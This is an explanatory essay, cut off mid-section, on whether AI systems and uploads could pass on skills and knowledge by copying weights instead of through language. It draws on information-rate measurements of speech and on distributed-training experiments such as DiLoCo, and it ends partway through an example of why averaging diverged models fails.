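# How digital minds could share skills and knowledge as files instead of through language

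## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. The term covers AI systems and uploads, which are hypothetical minds that began in human brains and now run as software. Whatever a digital mind has learned is stored as data, which computers can copy quickly and almost without error. Since the late 1990s, several writers on the future of AI have concluded from this that digital minds could give one another memories, skills and finished pieces of thinking by copying files, whereas people have to talk, write, demonstrate and practise.

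The usual example is French. Someone who has spent five years learning it can explain the subjunctive to a friend, recommend a textbook and correct the friend's accent, but the friend still has to put in most of the five years. If a machine had learned French, a second machine might need only a file from the first.

### How the claim developed

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the claim repeatedly from 1999 on. In *Man and Machine Become One*, an interview with BusinessWeek, he gave it as the first of several reasons why machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence (Kurzweil, 1999). He said that people spend years teaching language to each child, while a machine that had mastered something could immediately send it to millions of others over a wireless network. A single machine could therefore become expert in any number of disciplines.

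Kurzweil (2000) gave the French example a year later in a Time magazine article, *Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?*, along with a physical reason for the difference. A person's knowledge lies in a vast pattern of connections between neurons and of concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Nobody can quickly read that pattern out of one brain, let alone write it into another. Engineers who built artificial equivalents of neuron clusters would "almost certainly" add what he called quick-downloading ports. The ports are a design decision, so the argument depends on somebody wanting to build them and knowing how.

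Kurzweil also gave an existing example. In a symposium talk printed in Partisan Review (2000), he said that he and his colleagues had spent years training one computer to recognise speech. It worked through ten thousand hours of recordings with transcripts and automatically adjusted its patterns after each mistake. Anyone who wanted a notebook computer to recognise speech could skip this training by loading the program, which contained the resulting patterns. The example is narrow because the notebook received a complete trained system and had no earlier learning for the new ability to fit into. A mind that already knew English and law would have to fit French in with what it had already learned.

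Kurzweil (2005) made the comparison with language explicit in *The Singularity Is Near*, contrasting the "extremely high speed" of sharing between machines with the very slow sharing that people manage through speech and writing. He called this perhaps the most important strength of machine intelligence and expected machines eventually to download skills from humans too. He repeated the French example almost unchanged in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). These passages do not specify what the file would contain or how the receiving machine would take it in.

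In the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. One advantage is memory sharing. Bostrom writes that brains need long periods of training and mentorship, whereas digital minds could acquire memories and skills by swapping data files. He imagines a billion copies of one AI program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned during the previous hour.

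Bostrom then added a restriction that Kurzweil's versions lack. Direct memory transfer needs "standardized representational formats", which means that the mind that passes something on (the sender) and the mind that takes it in (the receiver) must encode what they know in the same way. Some pairs of machine intelligences therefore could not easily swap high-level thoughts, including any two first-generation uploads. The summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, retains some of this restriction by saying that digital minds could share memories "at least for some forms of AI".

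Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), published two years before Bostrom's book, lists "superior communication" and "transfer of skills" as separate advantages. Kurzweil treated them as one.

In his account, words are symbols that each mind maps onto its own conceptual space, the arrangement of concepts in which it thinks. Two people misunderstand each other when their mappings differ. Digital minds might reduce this problem in several ways. Copies of one mind would begin with very similar conceptual spaces. A purpose-built module could simulate how many different minds would interpret a message and add caveats to rule out the wrong readings. Minds could also send parts of their conceptual spaces in a standard language, or transmit far more information at once.

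Sotala treats skill transfer as a special case of copying a mind, in which only part of the mind is copied. "To the extent that skills can be modularized", minds could package them as self-contained modules and share them. In an extreme version, which he took from an earlier essay by Bostrom, a whole population relies on very few common modules for its skills, and each member learns only a few things for itself.

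### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

Kurzweil, Sotala and Bostrom wrote mostly about machines that nobody had built. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make it possible to test the claim, because what they learn is stored in files.

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. Text enters as tokens, units that are each a word or part of a word. The network turns every token into a list of numbers, and a series of layers transforms the list. In its simplest form a layer computes

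h = f(Wx)

Here x is the input list, W is a table of numbers that multiplies it, f is a simple fixed function (for example, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and h is the list passed to the next layer. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The numbers in W are the weights. Training changes them in many small steps that each bring the network's predictions a little closer to real text, and the model's long-term learning consists of their final values. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The lists x and h are activations, temporary numbers that the network computes for the current input. A thousand users can talk to a model at once through the same weights, while each conversation produces its own activations.

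Developers usually train a base model once on a large, general body of text, then fine-tune it for each new job, which means training it further on narrower data, such as French legal documents. If the weights are W₀ before fine-tuning and W₁ after it, the difference W₁ − W₀, called a task vector, is every change that fine-tuning made to the weights. A developer can also leave W₀ unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which can be saved as a separate file.

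Another store, the KV cache, holds the model's working memory. As a model reads, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find the relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. The program keeps these lists in the cache so it doesn't have to compute them again.

Suppose a model knows French, has just read a 200-page contract to find conflicting clauses, and remembers that its user dislikes long emails.

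The model's French is a skill stored in its weights. If the base model had no French and fine-tuning added it, the skill is in the task vector, along with whatever else that training changed. The model's analysis of the contract is in its activations while it works, and the part that persists from one token to the next is in the KV cache. Once the model writes out its conclusions, there is also a second, much shorter version of the analysis in tokens.

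The memory about emails could be in any of three places. If it comes from earlier in the same conversation, it is in the KV cache. If a developer has trained the model on old conversations, it may be in the weights. Many assistants also keep a file of notes and add it to the model's input when a new session begins, and a memory stored there is ordinary text.

Copying a memory can therefore mean copying a written note or copying a model's weights. A note about emails takes up perhaps a hundred bytes, and the receiver still has to read it as language. Seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes, and the memory is somewhere among them with no label. An upload would present a similar difficulty, because its knowledge of French and its memories would all be numbers in a simulation of neurons and their connections, arranged as they were in one particular brain.

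### Four kinds of transfer

"Sharing what a mind knows" can refer to four operations, and they make very different demands.

The simplest method is to copy a whole mind. The computer duplicates every number in it and runs the result, and nobody has to understand what any of the numbers do. Bostrom calls this duplicability and contrasts it with biological reproduction, in which each new brain starts out helpless and remembers nothing its parents learned. According to Sotala, a child needs close to two or even three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, while copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. But copying creates a new mind without teaching an existing one anything, and it shares only what the original learned before it was copied. Sotala and Valpola (2012)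 observe that earlier writers mostly assumed two copied uploads would share their old memories but have no special means of sharing anything new.

Copies of a digital mind could pool what they learn, as Bostrom's billion synchronised programs do. Suppose two copies start with the same weights, W. One learns something that changes its weights by A, and the other learns something else that changes its weights by B. The most obvious way to give both copies both changes is to set their weights to W + A + B. The copies share a format because they share an origin, but somebody still has to combine the changes that arose separately. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, has since made this kind of pooling central to his argument that digital intelligence may surpass biological intelligence.

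The French example describes transferring a single skill. The receiver has its own history and wants to keep it, so it should gain French without losing anything or picking up the sender's opinions or memories. This requires finding the skill in the sender, separating it from everything else, and fitting it into a mind that may have developed differently.

Sending a current thought doesn't permanently change the receiver's long-term store. For example, one model has worked through a contract, and another needs the result now, in more detail than a written summary would give. This kind of sharing falls under communication in Sotala's list of advantages. In its most extreme form, minds would join together and exchange thoughts directly.

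Writers often move from one of these operations to another without saying so, although success at one is weak evidence about the others. Kurzweil promised skill transfer with his French example but supported it with speech-recognition software, where a whole trained system is copied. Bostrom's entry on memory sharing opens with digital minds in general swapping files of memories and skills, but its example is a population of identical programs that pool what they learn.

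### The argument in five premises

Written out in steps, the argument needs five premises:

1. Language carries little information per second.
2. Language loses much of what the speaker knows.
3. A digital mind stores what it has learned in a form that a computer can copy exactly.
4. Someone, or some program, can separate the wanted part from the rest.
5. The receiver can use what arrives.

If all five hold, digital minds can pass on what they know faster and more completely than language allows.

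The premise about speed concerns bandwidth, the number of bits a channel carries per second. The premise about loss concerns fidelity, how closely what the receiver gets matches what the sender had. A channel can do badly on one and well on the other. Dictating a telephone directory is slow, but the listener can get every number right. A fluent speaker could dictate everything she can say about French and the listener still could not follow a French film, because she cannot put much of her skill into words.

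Both premises also depend on who is talking. Kurzweil had human speakers in mind. Sotala points out that people can listen and read only so fast before they stop understanding, but adds that more processing power and greater skill at matching concepts could plausibly raise that limit. Two digital minds may therefore communicate much better in ordinary language than two people do, which would make the advantage of sending a file smaller than the comparison with people suggests.

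An exact copy has the same bits as the original, so every number in it is the same. This does not guarantee that the numbers will have the same effect in another system, so the argument needs its last premise, which is where Bostrom's restriction about formats applies.

The premise about separation corresponds to Sotala's phrase about skills that minds can modularise. In his paper, a mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. He defines it by what it does, and notes that psychologists who propose such modules in humans do not claim that each one must occupy a specific part of the brain. A mind could therefore have a French module without having a region for French that a programmer could copy.

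The four kinds of transfer depend on different sets of premises. Copying a whole mind requires only an exact copy and a machine that can run it, so it would still be possible even if nobody ever managed to isolate a skill. Pooling among copies also requires a way to combine their changes. Skill transfer requires the last three premises in full, and is most demanding between unlike minds. Sending a thought requires the same three premises, but for activations instead of weights.

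Sotala notes that several of the listed advantages, including superior communication and skill transfer, assume to varying degrees that someone can fairly easily work out how a digital mind operates and change it. The harder this is, the smaller these advantages become. Copyability depends instead on having enough hardware to run the copies.

He gives two reasons for doubt. The first, argued by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, is that it may be impossible to derive the behaviour of a whole mind from the behaviour of its small interacting parts. In that case an engineer could inspect every part and still not know which changes would add knowledge of French. The second is that intelligence may have no compact theory behind it and may instead be a collection of special tricks that accumulated one at a time. Improving such a mind could be difficult and slow.

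Sotala expected the difficulty to depend on the kind of mind. Designers can build an AI from the start to be easy to understand and modify. Uploads may be harder to work with, especially if they arrive before anyone fully understands the brain. Bostrom also ruled out easy memory transfer for first-generation uploads.

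## How much language carries compared with a copied file

The first two premises of the argument are that language carries little information per second and loses much of what the speaker knows. Researchers have measured the rate fairly well for people, but the loss is harder to quantify.

### Measuring speech in bits

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If one answer is likelier than the other, the reply carries less information. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the average information in a message as

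H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum covers all of them. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 carries about 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

Speech is partly predictable too. Most English speakers who hear "thank you very" know the next word is "much", so hearing it tells them almost nothing. A fair measure of how much information speech carries has to leave out whatever the listener could have guessed.

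*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages. The researchers had 170 native speakers read aloud translations of the same 15 short texts, and counted the syllables per second. They used separate collections of text to calculate, in bits, how hard each language's syllables are to predict from the one before in the same word. Multiplying the two figures gives each language's information rate in bits per second.

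The languages studied carried between about 5 bits per syllable (a choice among 32 equally likely syllables) and about 8 bits (a choice among 256), according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research agency CNRS. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, so all the languages had nearly the same rate, about 39 bits per second. At that rate, speakers would need almost eight syllables per second in a 5-bit language and about five in an 8-bit language.

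The true rate is probably lower, because listeners predict words from grammar, the topic and what they know about the speaker, as well as from the previous syllable. Coupé's team acknowledged this in their methods section, as Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Zheng and Meister use Shannon's 1951 estimate that English text carries about 1 bit per character after accounting for how well a reader can predict it. At that rate, a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

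The information rate of speech also depends on the speaker. People using a second language produce fewer syllables per second and pronounce them more fully, with less information in each. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that these two effects together give second-language speech a very low information rate.

### Whether people could use a faster channel

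Zheng and Meister argue that the slowness extends well beyond speech, and estimate that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist produces 10 bits per second by typing two words per second, at five characters per word and 1 bit per character.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" tests whether slow fingers explain people's low information rates by looking at competitions in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in almost 18 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in only about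 5.

If these estimates are right, speech is slow because the people using it are slow, so a better channel would help them little. Elon Musk has said that people need a high-bandwidth brain implant because communicating through their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work equally well.

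The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate neglects the nervous system's unconscious control of the body. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to a chosen task. If a typist presses a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force isn't counted. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the figure as a rate of "task-relevant information flow". Zheng and Meister's own table also lists rates well above 10, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure is a reasonable rough estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, but it doesn't measure everything a skilled body does.

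In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests minutes or days later. Many of the experiments corrected for intelligent guessing by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising and got almost 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

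By Merkle's account, Landauer's estimate of how much people remember adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer titled a 1988 follow-up article *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

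Zheng and Meister get a higher limit by assuming that someone takes in 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years. That person would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

### The time it takes to send a trillion weights

Hinton compares the information in a sentence with the information that copies of a neural network can exchange. *Hinton living with alien beings*, a summary of one of his lectures, reports his figure of roughly 100 bits for a sentence. This fits Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, since a sentence of 20 five-letter words has about 100 characters. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weight changes.

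The ratio of ten billion to one compares the amount of data in a sentence with the amount in a full exchange. It leaves out how long each takes, so a calculation with speeds makes the difference clearer.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes. A data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits per second can send the file in 40 seconds. A typical American home connection, which downloads about 262 million bits per second according to Zimmer (2024) in the New York Times, would need about 17 hours. A person reading aloud at 39 bits per second would need about 13,000 years to convey the same number of bits.

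This calculation gives the correct file size but overstates the knowledge in the file. A file of a trillion random numbers would be as large and contain no knowledge. The more useful quantity is how much a model can store in each weight, which two research teams have measured.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. Because they had generated the birth dates, employers and other details, they could calculate exactly how many bits the facts contained. Their models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halved the file without reducing the 2-bit capacity.

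In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured memorisation using random sequences. Nobody can predict a random sequence from general rules, so any success in predicting one has to come from memory. As the researchers gave the models more sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Both teams worked with models far smaller than a trillion weights, so applying their results to one is an extrapolation. The two figures also measure different things, facts in one case and raw memorisation in the other. Even so, they allow a better calculation:

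| What someone reads aloud | Bits | Time at 39 bits per second | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number in the file, at 16 bits per weight | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 13,000 years | 51,000 years |
| Stored content at 3.6 bits per weight | 3.6 × 10¹² | 2,900 years | 11,400 years |
| Stored content at 2 bits per weight | 2 × 10¹² | 1,600 years | 6,300 years |
| A lifetime's memories, by Landauer's estimate | 10⁹ | 10 months | 3 years |

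The correction removes most of the 13,000 years, but if the 40-second transfer delivers 2 × 10¹² bits of stored content, it is still more than a billion times faster than speech at 39 bits per second.

By the table's rough figures, a large model with a trillion weights, at 2 bits per weight, can hold about 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person's lifetime. Hinton (2023) similarly wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

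As Sotala suggested, digital minds could also use language faster than people do. A model writing 100 tokens per second, with about four characters per token and 1 bit per character, would convey 400 bits per second, ten times the rate of speech. Writing out 2 × 10¹² bits would still take it about 160 years, but a thousand copies could divide the work and finish in about two months. The receiver would still have to learn from the text, which takes far more computing than loading a file. The speed premise therefore holds even for digital minds that exchange text.

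The size of a file is most misleading when the sender has learned only a little. Suppose one copy of the trillion-weight model trains on a 200-page contract. At 3,000 characters per page, the contract contains about 600,000 bits of information. Training might slightly change every weight, and the full set of changes would again take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, more than 25 million times as much. Those changes cannot contain more information about the contract than the contract itself. If the receiver is an identical copy, the sender could send the contract and let the receiver repeat the training. Sending the changed weights saves the receiver that work but requires sending far more data.

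Brains can also change many connections while learning little. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which scientists raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. However many connections changed, the kittens had learned only that lines are mostly near vertical, which is about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)). Zheng and Meister also calculate that specifying every connection in a human brain would take up to 50 terabytes, about ten thousand times the roughly 5 gigabytes that they think genes and a lifetime of experience could supply.

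Artificial networks seem to store more knowledge per connection than human brains do. Hinton told a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, that digital models "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" than people can.

### What gets lost in words

These rates measure how fast language carries information, not how accurately. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it without being able to state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps her balance through constant small corrections she could not list. A fluent French speaker notices a wrong preposition immediately but may not know which rule it breaks.

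Tacit knowledge matters even in technical work, where people try hard to write everything down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. No laboratory that relied only on written information succeeded. The successful builders had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

The case for sending a file is strongest for tacit skills, which are hard to put into words. A language model's ability to write French depends on a great many weights, and the model could not usefully describe them in a paragraph. Copying all the weights copies the ability even if no one can describe it. Text can also carry some tacit skill through distillation, in which the sender writes many examples and the receiver trains to imitate them, but the receiver may learn the skill imperfectly.

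Words can also lose information even when both people express themselves well. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a side effect is rare. The doctor means one patient in 5,000, and the patient imagines one in 20. The patient heard every word correctly, but the two people attach different meanings to "rare". Sotala, following work by Timo Honkela and colleagues, described this as a mismatch between conceptual spaces. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* similarly describes a listener as recovering "an approximation of the intended meaning".

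The doctor could fix this problem by giving the number, because both people understand fractions. When two people's concepts differ more deeply, the speaker has to explain them in other words, which the listener may also understand differently. Nobody has a good measure of how much meaning ordinary conversation loses this way, so the fidelity premise rests on examples like these rather than on a measurement like the 39-bit figure.

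### How a short message can do so much

The sentence "This contract is governed by French law" has about 40 characters and carries perhaps 40 bits. A lawyer who reads it may change her interpretation of every clause in a 200-page contract. She uses it to identify which part of her existing knowledge to apply, since the sentence itself contains almost none of that law. Someone who knows no French law can do very little with the same 40 bits.

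Zheng and Meister give a similar example of a paralysed person controlling a robotic exoskeleton. The words "sip beer" would be enough if the robot could predict what its user wanted and work out the movements itself. Sending every joint angle would take far more data to achieve the same result.

The bit counts above are therefore a poor measure of how useful a message is. A sentence may be as useful as a large file if the receiver already has the skill it relies on, but it won't help a receiver who lacks that skill, such as the friend who speaks no French.

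In TMTPost's interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said language has another advantage because words preserve the interesting concepts that people have spent a long time abstracting. The pixels in an image, he said, are much further from the knowledge a learner wants. To illustrate this, he suggested trying to draw a picture that conveys the idea that a picture is worth a thousand words.

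The structure of language also helps. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, studied predictive information, which is how much the earlier part of a message reveals about the later part. It indicates how much a listener must keep track of. In their simulations, codes that minimised predictive information divided messages into roughly independent pieces that resemble words and phrases. Real languages also had less of it than comparison versions with a different structure. A listener can understand a new sentence because its pieces are familiar, whereas a list of weights has no such pieces for the receiver to recognise.

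More bandwidth can be worse if the receiver cannot use the signal. Engineers have tried to restore sight by implanting electrodes in the eye that use signals from a video camera to stimulate the cells leading to the optic nerve. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of this work, every patient with an implant is still legally blind. They recommend having a computer identify the objects and people in view and describe them aloud, which a device could already do in 2018.

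## Copies of one model that pool what each has learned

The third premise is that a digital mind stores what it has learned in a form that a computer can copy exactly. This is plainly true of a language model's weights. Hinton draws the stronger conclusion that exact copies can learn from different data and then combine the results, so that each copy benefits from experience it never had.

### Why knowledge can move between digital machines

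In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton attributes exact copying to engineers having chosen to design digital computers that follow instructions faithfully. The same program or the same weights will therefore run on any suitable machine. Hinton calls knowledge stored this way immortal because it survives the machine as long as someone keeps the file.

This reliability takes a lot of energy. To multiply two numbers, a digital chip drives transistors at high power to represent every bit, then combines the bits in many small operations. An analogue chip could represent an activation as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, which is how easily a component lets current through. The current through the component is then their product, and currents that meet on one wire add together. The chip would compute Wx, the main calculation in each layer, using very little power. Hinton suggests this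 may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

Analogue components vary, so no two chips behave in quite the same way. A learning procedure can find weights that exploit one chip's peculiarities, but those weights would be useless on another. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Brains have the same limitation. One person's connection strengths suit that person's neurons, so a perfect list of them would not help anyone else. A second analogue device has to learn from the first by distillation, and Hinton describes education of this kind as "a slow and painful process".

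The third premise therefore depends on the hardware. An AI system that ran on analogue chips to save power could not share its weights, however intelligent it was, but an upload could, because it would be software.

### Averaging the changes

According to Hinton, thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. The procedure has five steps:

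1. Start N copies of a model from the same weights, w.
2. Give each copy different data.
3. Let each copy train alone for H steps. Copy i now has the weights w + Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is everything its training changed.
4. Collect the changes and average them.
5. Give every copy the new weights, then return to step 2:

w ← w + (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 in four copies, and training changes it by +0.04, +0.02, 0 and −0.02. The average change is +0.01, so all four copies continue from 0.51.

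The number of steps between exchanges, H, strongly affects what this procedure achieves. Developers train most large language models with H = 1, which is called data-parallel training. Each copy reads its own batch of text and calculates a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which its error rises fastest. In the simplest form of training, the copy's change is Δᵢ = −ηgᵢ, where η sets the size of the step. The average change is then −η times the average gradient, which is the same step that a single model would take after reading all the batches together.

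With H = 1, the copies never develop separately, so they are more accurately described as one learner that reads many documents at once. This supports Hinton's explanation of how chatbots know so much, but it doesn't show that minds with different histories can merge those histories. Showing that would require copies that train alone for much longer.

Federated learning is an older method that allows this. Google researchers led by Brendan McMahan introduced it in 2017 to train models on data that stays on people's phones. A server sends the current model to a group of phones, each phone trains it on its owner's data, and the phones return only their weight changes. The server averages these changes and sends out the new model. The early work used small models, so it didn't show whether copies of a large language model could train separately for hundreds of steps and still work well when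 averaged.

### What happened when language models trained apart

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested this at the AI company Google DeepMind. They first trained a single model with 150 million weights for 24,000 steps. They then made eight copies, which each trained for another 64,000 steps and exchanged their changes every 500 steps. Each copy trained on a different group of similar documents, so the copies had different experiences.

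The results are in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. One copy that trained alone for the same number of steps reached 16.23. Eight copies that averaged after every step reached 15.30, and the eight DiLoCo copies reached 15.02 while exchanging data 500 times less often.

A single copy that did eight times as many steps in sequence took eight times as long and reached 14.72. Pooling therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that the single copy got from the same amount of training.

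DiLoCo doesn't use the plain average in the formula above, which performed poorly as the update rule. It uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each earlier update forward. If Δ̄ is the average change and v is a running total of past averages, a standard way to write the update with the team's settings is

v ← 0.9v + Δ̄

w ← w + 0.7(Δ̄ + 0.9v)

The method tolerated infrequent exchanges and lost updates. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when the copies exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. Randomly discarding half of the copies' updates raised perplexity by 2.1%. These results were better than earlier work suggested. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues trained image classifiers in a similar way and found that accuracy suffered with 16 copies, even though the copies exchanged updates every eight steps.

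Google's researchers have since tried the method on larger models, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). They kept the total amount of text fixed, divided it among the copies, and measured the effect on loss, a score for errors in predicting the next token. With eight copies, loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training and four did slightly worse. The advantage with two copies probably came from the momentum, because a single copy using the same update rule did equally well.

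Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced the amount of data further. Their two copies exchanged a few layers at a time, continued training while the data travelled, and rounded each number they sent to 4 bits. Trained on 250 billion tokens of text, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss as ordinary training after exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The team estimated that the run would take about 9 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training.

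The copies in these systems had to exchange updates on a shared schedule, so one slow machine could delay the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program combines updates from whichever copies are ready and gives more influence to copies that have trained on more text. In a routine application of the third premise, a copy that has been offline too long loads the current weights and the training algorithm's internal records from a working copy, then carries on from there without training on what it missed.

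| System | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Model size | Result, with ordinary training in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 8 | 500 | 150 million | Perplexity 15.02 (15.30) |
| Charles and colleagues | 4 | 30 | 10 billion | Loss 2.096 (2.090) |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 2 | 100 | 1 billion | Loss 2.45 (2.45) |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 8 | 24 | 9 billion | Text tests 68.0% (67.8%), image tests 55.3% (56.2%) |

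The method also works over real long-distance networks. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The comparison is somewhat artificial, as the technical paper acknowledges, because anyone planning conventional training between distant sites would arrange faster links first.

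*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger model, with 72 billion weights, that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave during the run, so the organisers used a system to check contributions. The finished model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place.

These experiments are good evidence that copies can pool general ability, but they provide much less evidence about whether copies can pool particular facts. The tests cover grammar, common sense, school science and other things that appear throughout the training text, so every copy probably encountered them. None of the experiments tested whether the averaged model retained a fact that only one copy had read.

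### How averaging dilutes a rare fact

Suppose a thousand copies of a model each work in a different town, and one learns that its town's bridge has closed. The others learn unrelated things about their own towns.

When someone asks whether the bridge is open or closed, the model computes a score s and gives "closed" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Before training, the score s is −4, so the model gives "closed" a probability of 1.8%. The copy in that town trains on the news, which raises s by 8, to +4, and the probability to 98.2%. For simplicity, we assume the score changes in proportion to the weights.

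Averaging divides the copy's change by a thousand, so the score rises by 0.008 instead of 8. Every copy, including the one that had learned about the bridge, now gives "closed" a probability of 1.81%. If all thousand copies had read the news, the average would have kept the full change.

Adding the changes together without dividing by a thousand would instead keep the full increase of 8, but it would also apply the other 999 changes at full strength. Suppose each of those moves the bridge score by 0.3, up or down at random. They partly cancel, but their total is typically about 0.3 × √999, or 9.5, in either direction, which is larger than the 8 from the news. The model could easily end up certain that the bridge is open. Anything that all the copies learned would also be a thousand times too strong, so a slight preference for shorter answers might leave the model hardly able to write a sentence.

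Real updates resemble the random part of this example. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that different copies' changes are almost at right angles to one another, meaning that they have little in common. The average of M such changes, each of length R, has a length of about R/√M. With 1,000 copies, the average would be about 1/32 as long as each copy's own change.

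The team dealt with this by averaging the directions of the changes and then stretching the result back to normal length. With 16 copies, using this method for most of the model raised the average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests. The method would do little for the bridge, because stretching the average by a factor of 32 raises the score for "closed" by 0.25 instead of 0.008, and its probability to 2.3%.

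Momentum also makes up for some of the dilution. With DiLoCo's settings, each average change eventually moves the weights by 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 times its own size, if we ignore how later training responds. With eight copies, this is seven eighths of the sum of their changes, so DiLoCo nearly adds the changes together. Charles and colleagues found that the best setting for the size of the shared update rises with the number of copies, which fits this explanation. But with a thousand copies, the same settings would keep only seven thousandths of the news about the bridge, and raising them enough to keep all of it would bring back the interference.

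As with the 200-page contract, it would be much easier to send all thousand copies an isolated fact like "the bridge has closed" as text and let each one train on it. Averaging is useful for things that many copies have partly learned, such as a language or a style of reasoning.

### Why copies that drift apart stop averaging well

Dilution affects even copies that have barely changed. A different problem appears when copies train separately for so long that they arrive at different solutions to the same task.

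A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its output should equal its input. Any weights with a × b = 1 are perfect. One copy has a = 1 and b = 1. A second copy has drifted slightly, to a = 1.1 and b = 0.91. Averaging their weights gives a = 1.05 and b = 0.955, which multiplies the input by 1.003 and is still almost perfect.

Now suppose the second copy had reached a = −1 and b = −1. This is also a perfect solution, because the two minus signs cancel. But averaging the two copies' weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero whatever the input.

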